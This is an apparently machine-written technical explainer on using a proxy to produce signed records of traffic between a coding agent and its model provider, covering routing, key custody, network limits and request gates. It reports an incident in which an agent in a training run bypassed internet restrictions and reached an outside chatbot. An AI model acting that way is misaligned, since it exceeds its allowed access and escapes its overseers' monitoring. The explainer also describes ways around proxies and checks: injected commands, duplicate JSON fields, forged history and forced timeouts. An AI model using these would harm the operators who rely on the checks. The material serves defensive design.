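# Attestation of model traffic by a proxy between an agent and its model provider

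## The proxy's position and the two meanings of attestation

Attestation of model traffic means producing cryptographic evidence about the messages between an AI agent and its provider, the company that runs the model and answers requests over the internet. The evidence is for someone who did not see the messages, such as an auditor, a customer or a colleague who has to approve the agent's work. An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop, carries out the actions specified in the model's responses and sends back the results. The evidence comes from a proxy, a server that forwards requests and responses between the agent and the provider.

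Vendors also sell this proxy under the names gateway, router and relay. Fluency Security's *The LLM Proxy, and How to Put Your Agents Behind One* lists the usual reasons organisations install one: it keeps the provider's key off developers' laptops, lets the organisation cap its spending and trace usage to a person, and opens every request to audit. Audit is the reason that matters here, and its scope depends on where the proxy sits and who runs it.

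### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a reviewer later receives a patch with a note that the agent fixed the test using a named model. The reviewer did not watch the agent work, so she must use the patch, the note and the proxy's records to decide how much of the note to believe. The note contains three claims: the test failed before and passes now, the agent's work made it pass, and the named model supplied that work.

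The work happens in turns. The client, the software on the agent's side that builds requests and runs tools, starts by sending the model's name, the messages so far and a list of tool definitions. Each definition gives a tool's name and the form its input must take. One of the tools runs shell commands.

The model cannot run a command. *How tool use works*, in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, known as a tool call, other code performs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. In Anthropic's format, a response that contains a tool call has a stop reason of `tool_use` and one or more blocks, each with an identifier, the name of a tool and the input for it. In this case the input might be the command that runs the failing test.

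The client runs the command on the developer's machine, puts the output, "1 failed", into a `tool_result`, and sends it in the next request. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the identifier matches the result to the call. The model receives the error message and returns another tool call, perhaps an edit to a source file. The loop continues until a response contains no tool call, only a sentence such as "the test now passes".

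Some tools, such as Anthropic's web search, run on the provider's servers. But a shell command runs on the client's side, outside the proxy's view, so all the proxy receives about the test result is text that the client sent.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates a response into two parts, *r* = (*x*, *c*), where *x* is the prose for the developer and *c* is the part that the client executes. The agent's next action depends on *c*. With a coding agent, *c* can be a shell command or a package installation, and it runs with the developer's authority.

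### Why the proxy sees everything

Without a proxy, the client and provider share one encrypted connection. TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, encrypts the traffic between two endpoints and lets the client use a certificate to check that it has reached the intended server. With an ordinary proxy in the middle, the client's TLS session ends at the proxy, and the proxy opens a second session to the provider.

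*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proxy handles a request between the agent and the provider. The proxy authenticates the caller, picks an account with a provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, relays the response as it streams back and counts the tokens for billing. To do this it decrypts the traffic, so the prompt, source code, tool calls and test output, along with any passwords they contain, exist inside the proxy as plaintext for the length of each request.

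The proxy gets the plaintext without breaking any encryption because the user configured the client to connect to it. An eavesdropper on the network would have to forge a certificate or defeat the cipher, as Luo and colleagues point out. The "proxy seam" is the point where the two TLS sessions meet. The exchange is unencrypted there, so one piece of software can read, refuse or change it, or sign a record of it.

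The access that lets the proxy attest to the traffic also lets it alter the traffic. If it replaces *c* with another well-formed command *c′*, both TLS sessions still verify, because each protects only its own hop. The client runs *c′* as it would have run *c*, because it never checks whether the model produced the command. It doesn't need this check on a direct connection, where TLS already establishes that the bytes came from the provider. In the running example, a proxy could insert a weakness into the agent's edit without making the test fail.

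*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no provider enforces cryptographic integrity between client and model, and that 9 of the 428 routers examined were injecting malicious code.

Encrypting the whole message from client to provider would remove the vulnerability, but it would also hide the fields that the proxy needs for routing. A proxy that enforces a policy on commands or records them needs to read even more. Xie and colleagues conclude that with an ordinary provider, some party on the path must hold the plaintext, and users can choose only what form their trust in that party takes. That seems right for any proxy that has to read what it forwards. The useful question is then what evidence such a party can give of its own conduct.

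### Hashes, signatures, issuers and verifiers

Nearly all of that evidence relies on two tools. The first is a hash function, which turns content of any length into a short string of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). The same content always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a very different hash, and there is no known practical way to find two different pieces of content with the same hash. Someone can therefore publish the hash of a response today without publishing the response itself, and anyone can later use the hash to check whether a response they produce next month is the same one. A hash used this way is called a commitment.

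A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. Nobody can make a valid signature for a new message without the private key. A successful check establishes that the message was signed with the matching private key and has not changed since. Neither this check nor any other cryptography applied to the message can establish whether it is true.

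Together the two tools give the simplest signed record of an exchange. For a request *q* and a response *r*, with *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings end to end, the signature is

σ = Sign(private key, *H*(*q*) ‖ *H*(*r*)).

The issuer is the party whose key signs the record, for now the proxy's operator. The verifier, here the reviewer or her software, checks the record before relying on it. She recomputes the hashes of the request and response she was given, compares them with the hashes in the record, and checks the signature σ against the issuer's public key. If one character of the model's response has changed since the signing, the hash comparison fails.

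The verifier also needs a reason to trust the issuer. In *AEX*, a proposed format for signed records of model API traffic, Guan (2026) states that finding an issuer's public key on its website is not a reason to trust it, so the verifier must decide beforehand which issuers to accept. If the issuer is malicious, the record proves only that this issuer signed it.

Projects differ on who should issue the signed record, even when they all call it a "receipt". *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes one scheme in which the signing key can be held by the agent's own process, which is the weakest arrangement, by an intermediary that the operator runs, or by an independent witness, an option that was still planned. Several of the receipt-signing proxies that the paper covers sit between the agent and its tools, so their receipts cover tool traffic rather than traffic between the agent and the model.

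### A record of an exchange and evidence about a machine

So far, "attestation" has meant a signed statement that a particular request and response passed through the proxy. Engineers also use the word for remote attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence of which code a machine is running. People easily confuse the two, partly because both involve a signature.

Remote attestation usually starts from an enclave, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its contents. When code loads into the enclave, the platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code image. The hardware then signs a document that contains the measurement. A remote party checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

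Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, give the roles in this procedure their standard names. Their document is an architecture from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops technical standards for the internet. Applied to an enclave-based proxy, the roles come out as follows:

- The Attester is the proxy's enclave. It produces Evidence, a set of claims about itself that includes the measurement.
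- The Endorser is the maker of the hardware, which vouches that the device can produce sound Evidence.
- The Reference Value Provider supplies the measurement to expect. Here that would be whoever publishes the proxy's code.
- The Verifier appraises the Evidence against those values and issues an Attestation Result.
- The Relying Party acts on the result. In the running case that is the reviewer.

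One party can hold several roles, so a reviewer who checks the Evidence with her own software is both Verifier and Relying Party. She can also have a service check it. In the passport model, the proxy obtains a result from the service and presents it to her. In the background-check model, she forwards the proxy's Evidence to the service herself. The issuer of a signed record is not one of these roles, and it differs from an Attester in that it makes a statement about traffic rather than giving evidence about itself.

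Either kind of attestation can exist without the other. Suppose the team's operator runs the proxy on an ordinary rented server and signs every exchange. The reviewer receives valid records: a request that names the model, a tool call that runs the test, and a result that reads "passed". She knows that the operator's key signed them, but she doesn't know what software was running, and the operator could have typed the whole conversation by hand before signing it. Guan explicitly allows this arrangement, noting that an issuer may exist without an enclave.

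AEGIS, a router built by Xie and colleagues, is the reverse case. Its enclave passes requests and responses through byte for byte, and a small program next to the client releases nothing until it has verified the enclave's measurement. While the agent works, its user has good grounds to believe that the operator can neither read nor alter the exchange. But the enclave logs no message bodies and keeps no state between requests, so a later reviewer cannot use AEGIS to check what the model returned. Xie and colleagues did not aim to provide portable signed receipts, though they note that a deployment could add them for offline checking.

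A design can also combine the two kinds of attestation. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a wrapper program runs in an enclave between an agent and its user. For each user input *x* and response *r*, the hardware signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and the commitment *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The user learns that a specific published program handled that input and response. A proxy on the model path could use the same construction for *q* and *r*.

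Even then, the measurement only identifies the code. As Xie and colleagues write, "attestation proves code identity, not benignity". A dishonest program also has a valid hash, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it builds to the measured image.

### Three parties who might cheat

Which of these arrangements the reviewer should want depends on whom she distrusts.

The proxy's operator can alter traffic, omit exchanges from the record or invent them. Xie and colleagues design against such an operator and assume that the provider and the model are honest.

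The developer, the developer's employer or an agent acting on its own behalf may control the client. Whoever controls it composes every request and runs every command, and could write "passed" into a tool result without running the test. Luo and colleagues exclude malicious agent software from their scope.

The provider could serve a cheaper model under the requested name or add hidden instructions to the prompt. Guan states that a signed record in his format does not prove which model weights ran or that there were no hidden prompts.

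The table shows how four kinds of evidence fare against each of these adversaries, assuming that the other two parties are honest. The last row refers to a proposal by Luo and colleagues, in which the provider signs the executable part of each response and a small program beside the client checks the signature before the client acts.

| Evidence | Against the proxy's operator | Against whoever controls the client | Against the provider |
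|---|---|---|---|
| Record signed with the operator's key | Weak: the operator can sign a falsehood, but cannot easily disown it later | Fixes what passed through the proxy, not what the client ran | Fixes what the provider returned, not which model ran |
| Remote attestation of the proxy's code, without records | Strong against tampering, if the code is sound and the hardware holds | None | None |
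| Record signed by attested proxy code | Strong against altered or invented exchanges, on the same conditions; records can still go missing | Fixes what passed through the proxy, not what the client ran | Fixes what the provider returned, not which model ran |
| Provider's signature on its response | Exposes changes to the signed part | Fixes what the provider sent, not what the client ran | Ties the provider to its answer, not to a model |

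The cells assume that the proxy's operator and the party in control of the client are different, but in practice they are often the same. A company that runs coding agents may well run the proxy too, and a record signed with the operator's key is then the company's statement about itself. If the reviewer works for a customer, the company that wants her to accept the fixed test also holds the key that signed the record of it. Attested code prevents the company from inventing an exchange at the proxy, but the company still owns the machine on which the test is supposed to have run.

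## Making the agent's model calls pass through the proxy

A proxy can attest only to the calls that reach it. Suppose the coding agent sends nineteen requests through the proxy and one straight to a provider. The reviewer gets nineteen valid records, but nothing in them shows that the twentieth call happened, and that call may have produced the fix. Lens' *Models*, part of the documentation for a platform that runs agents in isolated environments, lists the auditing and spending limits that a proxy makes possible and adds: "None of this is available for a call the platform never sees."

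The share of calls that bypass the proxy can be large even when nobody is hiding anything. Snowflake, a data company that sells a gateway, says that when it first compared its own telemetry with its providers' bills, nearly 50% of the spending was "dark spend". This is a vendor's account of its own costs, so the figure is only a rough indication.

For full coverage, an operator needs to point the client at the proxy, take the provider key away from the agent, block the agent's other outbound connections, and put the proxy and its signing key where the agent cannot reach them.

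### The base address

Every client has a setting, called the base address or base URL, for where it sends model requests. The default is the provider's address. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads the setting from the environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which the operator sets to the proxy's address. Most gateways accept requests in the providers' own formats, so the only other change the client needs is a new credential, as Fastly's *Gateway* notes of its product.

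An operator can also send traffic to a proxy through the standard variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but this method suits attestation less well. According to Anthropic's guide to secure deployment, the base address delivers model requests to the proxy in a form it can read and change, while `HTTPS_PROXY` sends them through an encrypted tunnel. The proxy can't read the tunnel's contents unless the operator also installs the proxy's own certificate on the agent's machine, which allows the proxy to decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic.

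The proxy adds little delay. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PayPal's gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers, added a median of 4 ms per request and 11 ms at the 99th percentile, at more than 2,200 requests per second. The test used a simulated provider and excluded response handling, so a proxy that also checks and signs whole exchanges will add more.

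Maintaining the proxy is a bigger burden than the delay it adds. Anthropic warns that Claude Code gains capabilities with each release, and that a gateway that doesn't forward them breaks the corresponding features. The gateway also has to stream responses as they arrive and return the provider's errors word for word, because Anthropic's client uses the wording of some errors to recover from them.

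A base address is only a setting, so anyone who can edit the client's environment can point the client somewhere else. Part of the work can also miss the proxy by accident. A variable set in a terminal lasts only for that terminal session. Claude Code's desktop app takes its routing from a different configuration, and its cloud sessions do not apply the gateway variables at all, according to Anthropic. A developer could start the bug fix in the terminal, finish it in a cloud session and hand over an incomplete record in good faith.

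An organisation can distribute the base address in a managed settings file, which overrides whatever the developer sets. From version 2.1.285, the `allowedProviders` option also makes Claude Code refuse to start a session that points anywhere else. Because the client enforces both rules itself, they don't restrict a modified copy of the client or a different program on the same machine. They prevent accidental bypass, but a reviewer who suspects deliberate bypass needs the controls outside the client.

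### Key custody

Setting only a base address leaves another gap. Anthropic notes that if the developer has no gateway credential, Claude Code keeps using their saved claude.ai login. The requests still pass through the proxy, but the machine holds a login that also works without the proxy.

The remedy is for the proxy to hold the provider key, the credential the provider uses to authorize and bill requests. The agent gets a substitute key that only the proxy accepts, and the proxy replaces it with the provider key before forwarding each request.

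Products make the substitute credential in different ways. Fastly issues a "virtual key", a separate credential that the gateway maps to a provider credential. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes sandboxes, isolated environments for running an agent, in which the agent sees only a placeholder such as `proxy-managed`. A proxy on the host machine overwrites the authentication header with the real key. The placeholder is not secret and does not identify the caller, but a virtual key can. Anthropic advises one gateway key per developer so that the organisation can attribute usage. This is useful for signed records because the proxy can then include in each record whose key made the call.

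Companies mostly adopt key custody to limit theft. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes the usual scenario, in which malicious text tricks the agent into printing the keys in its environment, but the attacker gets tokens that work only behind the trusted proxy. Key custody also helps with attestation. If no other copy of the provider key exists, every call billed to that account must have passed through the proxy, so the proxy's records can be checked against the provider's bill.

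Keeping a key outside the sandbox does not control which programs inside can use it, though. Docker's *Isolation layers* notes that an SSH private key stays on the host, but any process in the sandbox can request a signature made with it. Similarly, any script in the sandbox that has the substitute key can call the model through the proxy and get records as valid as the coding agent's, because a record ties a call to a key and not to a particular program.

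Holding the credentials in the proxy concentrates risk there, because the proxy already sees all the plaintext and can now also spend money on model calls. Sasidharan and colleagues list this among the limitations of PayPal's gateway, which is a high-value target because it brokers credentials for every provider. The gateway fetches secrets from a managed store at runtime. Anthropic does something similar in Claude Tag, its agent for Slack, where the proxy retrieves a credential from a separate store only when a request matches a rule.

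Key custody also protects only one account. An agent with a key to another account, at the same provider or a different one, can still use it. Lens singles out OpenRouter, a reseller of model access, because one key there gives access to roughly 60 vendors. ZenML acknowledges a gap in its own demonstration of the technique. The container that runs the model's commands holds no credential, but it shares a network with the service it is supposed to reach through the proxy, so it can contact that service directly.

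### Outbound network limits

So the operator also has to block the sandbox from connecting to anything except the proxy, unless someone has allowed the connection.

Anthropic's guide describes several ways to force the agent's traffic through a proxy. A container, which isolates a program but shares the host's operating system kernel, can run with no network at all, so that it can only communicate out through a local socket to a proxy on the host. A virtual machine, which has its own kernel, can also run without an external network interface and reach the host's proxy over a private channel. In a cloud deployment, the agent's machines sit in a private subnet with no internet gateway, and firewall rules block all outbound traffic except to the proxy.

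Limits of this kind apply to every program in the sandbox, whereas the proxy variables affect only the programs that read them. Most common tools do, but the `fetch()` function in the JavaScript runtime Node.js ignores them by default. A test script that uses `fetch()` would therefore bypass the proxy on an open network, but its connection would fail under a default-deny rule.

The limits also have to cover more than web traffic. In Docker's sandboxes, all outbound TCP traffic passes through the host's proxy. UDP is off by default, ICMP is blocked, and an internal resolver applies the network policy to name lookups.

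A coding agent can't do much with access to a model alone. To fix a failing test, it may have to install a package or fetch a repository, and each of those needs another host on the allowlist. The University of Cambridge uses Docker's sandboxes with a default-deny profile and allows more domains project by project. When a request fails, the user reads the policy log to see what was blocked and why, then decides whether the project needs the domain. Most of the burden of the network limits comes from these interruptions and the time people spend dealing with them.

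For attestation, the allowlist should exclude model providers and their resellers. Lens lets an operator allow a provider's domain for agents that bring their own key. The platform still checks and logs the connection, but it forwards encrypted bytes without reading them. Lens' *Spending limits* explains that such a call leaves no usage record, and that although administrators get a list of the hosts a sandbox reached directly, the call count on it is "a floor rather than a total". A reviewer with that list would know that the agent had contacted another model, but not what the model had returned.

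Other allowed hosts carry some risk too. Anthropic points out that the agent can send data to any domain on the allowlist, which is a reason to keep the list short.

Even a perfect network rule controls only the sandbox's outbound connections. It does not prevent a small model from running inside the sandbox, or the developer from using another model on a second laptop. Closing the network therefore lets the operator claim that the sandbox contacted no outside model except through the proxy, but not that no other model helped with the fix.

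### Where the proxy and its signing key run

All of this assumes that the agent cannot change the setup. If the proxy runs on the same machine and under the same user account as the agent, the agent may be able to use shell commands to stop the proxy, rewrite its rules or read its signing key.

In Lens' *Sandbox Isolation*, the proxy runs as root, the system's administrator account, and the agent runs as an ordinary user. This separates them only as long as the agent cannot become root. Docker gives its agent administrator rights inside a virtual machine and runs the proxy outside it, on the host, so the separation depends on the virtual machine's boundary. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorising agents' tool calls, puts its gateway in a separate trust domain from the agent's host. The gateway's side holds the policy, the users' keys and the stored secrets, and the agent has no credential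 to read or rewrite them.

The signing key needs the same treatment. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep suggests asking any vendor of signed records where the signing key is and what the trust relationship is between that place and the agent's process. He has an interest in the answer because he develops Pipelock, a proxy that signs from a separate process, but the question is good. The possible answers match the three placements in *Notarized Agents* and differ mainly in who could forge a record.

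| Where the signing key is | Who could forge a record | What the arrangement costs |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own process | The agent, whoever controls the client, and anyone whose malicious text takes the agent over | Very little |
| In a separate process or machine under the same operator | The operator, and anyone who breaks into the proxy | All traffic must flow through the proxy, which needs its own user account or machine and its own key management |
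| At an outside company | That company, and anyone who steals its key | Hardest to deploy; another company has to see the traffic, or at least hashes of it |

Waldrep imagines an auditor asking how anyone knows the agent didn't sign a record of "access denied" when it had gained access. If the agent holds the signing key, the only answer is to trust the agent's software, but if a separate process holds it, the agent could not have signed the record. He adds that the deployment, not the program, provides this separation. If Pipelock is installed under the same user account as the agent, the result is the same as if the agent held the key.

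In the second row's setup, the company that runs the agent can still sign an invented exchange, unless an enclave keeps the signing key from the company too. Having a third party sign would also prevent this, but Waldrep has not yet built that and concedes that it's unclear who the third party should be.

An outside signer can't improve coverage, because the company still controls the sandbox's network and decides which calls reach the signer. The company could not forge a record of the twentieth call, but it could prevent one from being created. The network limits therefore matter just as much whoever signs.

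### Testing the routing

Anthropic's rollout instructions include a test that the proxy works. The operator sends a message from a developer's machine, so that the test covers the network path developers really use, and then looks for that message in the proxy's log. This establishes that the client can reach the proxy. It doesn't establish that the client has no other route, and for that the useful tests are the ones that should fail:

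- From inside the sandbox, under the agent's own user account, call the provider directly. The connection must fail before the provider answers. A reply that the key is invalid looks reassuring, but it came from the provider, so the request got out.
- Repeat the call with a program that ignores the proxy settings.
- From a machine with an open network, present the substitute key to the provider, which must reject it. Inside the sandbox the network block would hide a mistake in the key set-up.
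- Stop the proxy. If the agent still gets answers from a model, it has another source.
- As the agent's user, try to read the signing key and to change the network rules.

The operator should repeat these after any change to the allowlist or the sandbox, because one new entry can undo the result.

Between tests, failed attempts to bypass the proxy are the best warning available. OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA (2026), checks both the destination and the program making each connection, then denies and logs any connection that matches no policy. A log entry helps only if someone reads it, so each blocked call to a model provider should raise an alert.

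Harmless traffic can make such alerts hard to notice. Claude Code sends version checks and telemetry outside the gateway path, and on a closed network these show up as blocked connections. Anthropic provides a variable that turns off most of this traffic, but it also turns off automatic updates. Some checks go to Anthropic's own API address, including one that the client makes before it fetches a web page. Turning that check off requires a separate setting. An operator who leaves it on will see blocked calls to Anthropic's API address that are not model calls.

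An alert on blocked attempts also misses any attempt that succeeds by a route nobody thought to block. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard). OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A human reviewer acknowledged an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

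If one of the leading AI companies could be wrong about whether its sandbox was closed, a reviewer should be slow to accept the same assurance from a software team. A proxy could have signed an accurate record of every exchange it carried during that run, and the chatbot's answers would still have been missing. The signed records therefore don't establish that they include all the agent's model calls. That claim depends on the operator's network rules and tests, so the reviewer can reasonably ask for the test results and the log of blocked connections along with the records. When an alert fires, the safest response is to stop the agent at once, since it may make more unrecorded calls while it keeps running.

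## Allowing, refusing and altering requests and responses

The gate is the part of the proxy that allows, refuses or alters a request or response under a stated policy. With a gate, the reviewer can see not only the exchange between the agent and the model, as she would in a plain log, but also which rules the operator applied to it at the time.

### The checks on a request

In one request, the coding agent reports "1 failed" and waits for the model's next step. The gate should run the checks that need the fewest resources first, so that a bad request fails before it reaches the more demanding ones.

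1. Authenticate the caller. The substitute key identifies whose agent is calling, and therefore which policy applies.
2. Parse the body. If the JSON is malformed, the gate returns an error and stops.
3. Check the size. A crude cap on bytes should apply even before parsing, since a huge body can tie up the parser. A finer limit on the prompt's length comes afterwards.
4. Check that this caller may use the requested model and has budget left.
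5. Run the content checks. These look for passwords, for instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, and for anything else the policy forbids.
6. Replace the substitute key with the provider key and forward the request.

These steps take very different amounts of time. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate for tool calls inside an operating system. All the checks that need no model took 11.3 microseconds together, while a call with a model in the pipeline took 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. Early size limits also save work. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes Uber's production guardrail, which rejects the 2.1% of prompts that are too long before it schedules any work on a graphics processor.

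The budget check relies on the token counts that providers report. LangWatch, which makes a gateway, warns that a streamed response with a reported count of zero tokens passes the check without being counted, and recommends an alert whenever this happens.

A coding agent's client resends the whole conversation with every request. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior*, the manual for a gateway called AISIX, one old message that matches a content rule can therefore block every later request in the session. To avoid this, AISIX has an option to inspect only what follows the model's last reply. This option relies on the client being honest, because the client writes the history it sends. A dishonest client could put forbidden text in an "old" message and add an invented reply after it, and the gateway would forward the text to the model unchecked. An operator who distrusts the client should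 inspect everything, or compare the history with the messages that have already passed through the gateway.

### Forwarding the bytes that the gate inspected

A request travels as a string of bytes, and every program that receives it has to parse it again. JSON, the format these requests use, leaves open what a parser should do when an object contains the same field twice:

`{"model": "small-model", "model": "large-model", "messages": [...]}`

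Suppose a request contains the `model` field twice, and the gate's parser keeps the first value while the provider's parser keeps the last. The gate approves `small-model`, but the provider runs `large-model`, even though neither program has malfunctioned. If the proxy copies the value the gate read into its record, the reviewer gets the wrong model's name. The same ambiguity in a tool call could lead the gate to approve one command and the client to run another.

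*Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (2026) recommends that gateways reject repeated fields and forward the object they validated. In practice, the gateway parses the body once, checks the resulting object, writes it out in one unambiguous form and sends the new bytes.

The paper also recommends dropping fields that the format doesn't declare. That is safer, but it conflicts with Anthropic's warning that new Claude Code features break when a gateway doesn't forward such fields. An operator who follows both recommendations has to update the list of declared fields with each release of the client. Rewriting a request also makes the bytes the provider received differ from the bytes the client sent, so a signed record has to make clear which version it covers.

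### Holding a tool call in a stream

Responses usually arrive as a stream of small events while the model is still generating. The input to a tool call arrives this way too, as pieces of a JSON string. Anthropic tells developers that they can collect the pieces and parse them once the event that closes the block arrives. Suppose the model's next tool call arrives in two pieces:

`{"command": "pytest tests/`

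`test_login.py && git push"}`

The first piece of the call looks like an ordinary test run, and the second adds a push to the team's shared repository. The client can run the command as soon as it has both pieces, so a refusal that arrives after that is useless. The gate has to hold the call until it is complete and judge it before releasing it.

*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) makes the same point about text: a gate cannot recall a chunk it has released, so it must withhold the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern. Holding a whole tool call is safer than releasing the early pieces and withholding only the last, because some clients parse JSON before it is complete.

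Agate's *Threat Model* describes a security gateway that buffers everything between the events that open and close a tool call. So far Agate inspects traffic between a user's front end and the agent, and support for traffic between agent and model is planned. A Cisco gateway already inspects traffic between agent and model. It releases text after quick pattern scans, the first at 1,024 bytes by default and then whenever the text has grown by at least 500 characters. It holds tool calls until the stream has ended and they have passed a further inspection.

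A closing event doesn't guarantee a complete call. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* describes a mode in which the provider skips validation to deliver the pieces of the input sooner, so the input may be invalid JSON. A response that reaches its token limit can also stop in the middle of a parameter. *Class ResponseFunctionCallArgumentsDoneEvent*, a reference page for an OpenAI interface, notes that the "done" event also follows an interrupted or cancelled response. The gate should therefore check how the response ended and refuse any call that doesn't parse.

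The proxy can usually pass ordinary text through as it arrives, because a developer who reads a bad sentence can ignore it. This assumes that the client acts only on structured tool calls. If the client also extracts commands from the model's text, the proxy has to hold and check that text as well.

An operator who wants to check text must choose how much of it to hold. *SentGuard* (2026) points out that checking a whole response detects unsafe content only after the model has finished, while checking each token gives unstable decisions because it judges fragments. Its own system checks sentence by sentence. The gateway described in Traefik's manual *Parallel LLM Guard* takes the simplest approach. Once an operator turns on response checks, the gateway holds the entire response, so the client loses streaming.

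Some products that advertise checks on streams cannot stop a tool call this way. LangWatch's per-chunk checks skip tool-call fragments. For streamed output, Portkey reports the result of a check and leaves the client to act on it, which gives no protection when the client is under suspicion.

### The verdicts and what the client receives

Agate uses five verdicts, which cover most of what any gate can do. In plainer names they are allow, refuse, alter, hold and terminate.

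| Verdict | What the gate does | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Forwards the message unchanged | The same response as on a direct connection |
| Refuse | Blocks the request or the response | An error, or a refusal written in the format of a model's response |
| Alter | Forwards a changed version, for example with a password masked | A message that looks normal |
| Hold | Keeps the pieces until it can decide | Nothing yet, so the agent appears to pause |
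| Terminate | Cuts off a response that has already begun | An error event or a normal-looking final chunk, then the end of the stream |

A refused request never reaches the provider. The client gets an HTTP error code, 403 from Traefik's gateway and 422 from API7's. By the time a response is streaming, the gate has already sent a success code, so it must report any problem inside the stream. API7 sends an error event, while Cisco sends a block message in the same format as the provider's chunks, followed by the usual end marker.

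Agents handle bare errors badly. Help Net Security's *Traefik Triple Gate gains parallel safety pipelines*, which reports a company announcement, says that a 403 error can crash a multi-step workflow. Traefik therefore lets operators return a refusal message with a success status code instead. Atested, another vendor, replaces a refused tool call with a message explaining why it was refused, and the model then tries another approach or asks for guidance. In the running example, the gate could refuse the `git push`, and the agent could go back to fixing the test.

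Returning a sentence written by the gate is less disruptive to the agent but weakens the evidence. The client stores that sentence as the model's reply and sends it back with the next request, so a reviewer who reads the client's transcript would attribute it to the named model. The proxy's record therefore has to identify which words came from the gate.

Anthropic signs the blocks that contain its models' reasoning, so a block altered by a proxy would fail the signature check. API7 does not change these blocks even when a masking rule matches text inside them, so an operator who must keep that text from the provider has to refuse the request.

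A rule for tool calls can be as simple as a list of tool names. The sample configuration in LiteLLM's *Tool Permission Guardrail* allows the `Bash` tool, denies the `Read` tool and refuses any tool that no rule mentions. But an agent that can run shell commands can use them to read files, so denying `Read` achieves little while `Bash` is allowed. The gate for a coding agent therefore has to examine the command itself.

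### When a check fails to finish

A check can time out, crash or lose its connection to an outside service. A gate that then blocks the traffic fails closed, and one that lets the traffic through unchecked fails open. Failing closed keeps unchecked content out, but an outage at one small service can stop every agent in the company.

Products differ in whether they fail open or closed by default. Agate and the check in LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* fail closed, and API7 changed its default from open to closed in version 0.11.0. Fiddler has separate settings for two kinds of failure. Its check fails closed when the service is unreachable, but by default it fails open when the service answers and a detector inside it times out. An operator who read about only the first setting could wrongly assume that detector timeouts also fail closed.

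Whether a check fails open or closed should depend on what an unchecked message could do. Authentication, model permissions and tool-call inspection should fail closed, because nobody can take back a command that the client has run. A check for off-topic prose can fail open, since the likely result is a paragraph that someone ignores. The choice is harder for a budget check. For a small team, ten minutes of uncounted spending is probably better than ten minutes without agents, but with a thousand agents running it may not be.

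Acteon's *LLM guardrails* warns that an attacker who can force timeouts, for example with very large inputs, can get past a check that fails open. The share of refused calls stays flat or drops during such an attack, so Acteon advises operators to watch the error rate first. An early limit on input size also helps.

Whatever the setting, the record should list "unchecked" as a separate result. If the gate writes "allowed" after a timeout, the reviewer will think that a check passed when none finished. API7's gateway records a reason when a check fails open, but its manual warns that an empty field doesn't prove that the gateway screened every byte. For instance, the gateway doesn't scan models' reasoning, and it relays some types of event that it doesn't recognise.

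### How much delay the checks add

Suppose the gate checks each request with a pattern match that takes 40 ms, a small classifier that takes 180 ms and a model that takes 600 ms to judge the content. Running them one after another takes 40 + 180 + 600 = 820 ms. If they start together, the gate waits only 600 ms for the slowest to finish. Over the agent's 20 requests, this reduces the total wait from 16.4 seconds to 12.

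Traefik runs its checks in parallel and cancels the rest as soon as one refuses. This wastes compute because the most intensive check starts on every request, including those that the pattern match would have refused after 40 ms. Some checks also have to run in order. For example, if an outside company runs the classifier, the gate should mask passwords before sending it the text.

Published measurements suggest that these times are realistic. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the agent took 3.75 seconds per step on its own. A reviewing model that gave reasons for its verdict added 1.57 seconds, and a classifier that answered only "safe" or "unsafe" added 0.15 seconds. Because the classifier gives no reasons, however, someone has to examine the whole case from scratch whenever it raises an alarm.

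A quick check may also miss most of what it should catch. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) tested a general-purpose text classifier that took a median of 204 to 258 ms and stopped only 8–10% of the calls it should have stopped. A small language model took about 490 ms and stopped around 95%. Pairs of models run in sequence produced the fewest false alarms but took about 3 seconds.

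With enough engineering, a model-based check can be much faster. Uber's guardrail answers with a single token and reuses the roughly 93% of its prompt that never changes. Pal and colleagues measured a 90th-percentile time of 57 to 61 ms per check, excluding network time. Their system screens the user's request and the agent's final answer, but not the tool calls in between, which matter most with a coding agent.

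### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 10,000 tool calls pass through the gate and 10 of them are harmful. The check detects 90% of harmful calls and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It then flags

0.90 × 10 + 0.01 × 9,990 = 9 + 99.9 ≈ 109 calls,

of which 9/109, or about 8%, are harmful. Whoever handles the alerts will look at eleven harmless calls for every harmful one.

Better detection hardly changes this, since even a check that caught all 10 harmful calls would be right in only about 9% of its alarms. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about 47%, so when harm is rare, whether people can trust an alert depends mainly on the false-alarm rate.

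False alarms also add up within a single task. If a harmless task takes 20 calls, and each call has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a gate that refuses every flagged call would interrupt about 18% of such tasks (1 − 0.99²⁰).

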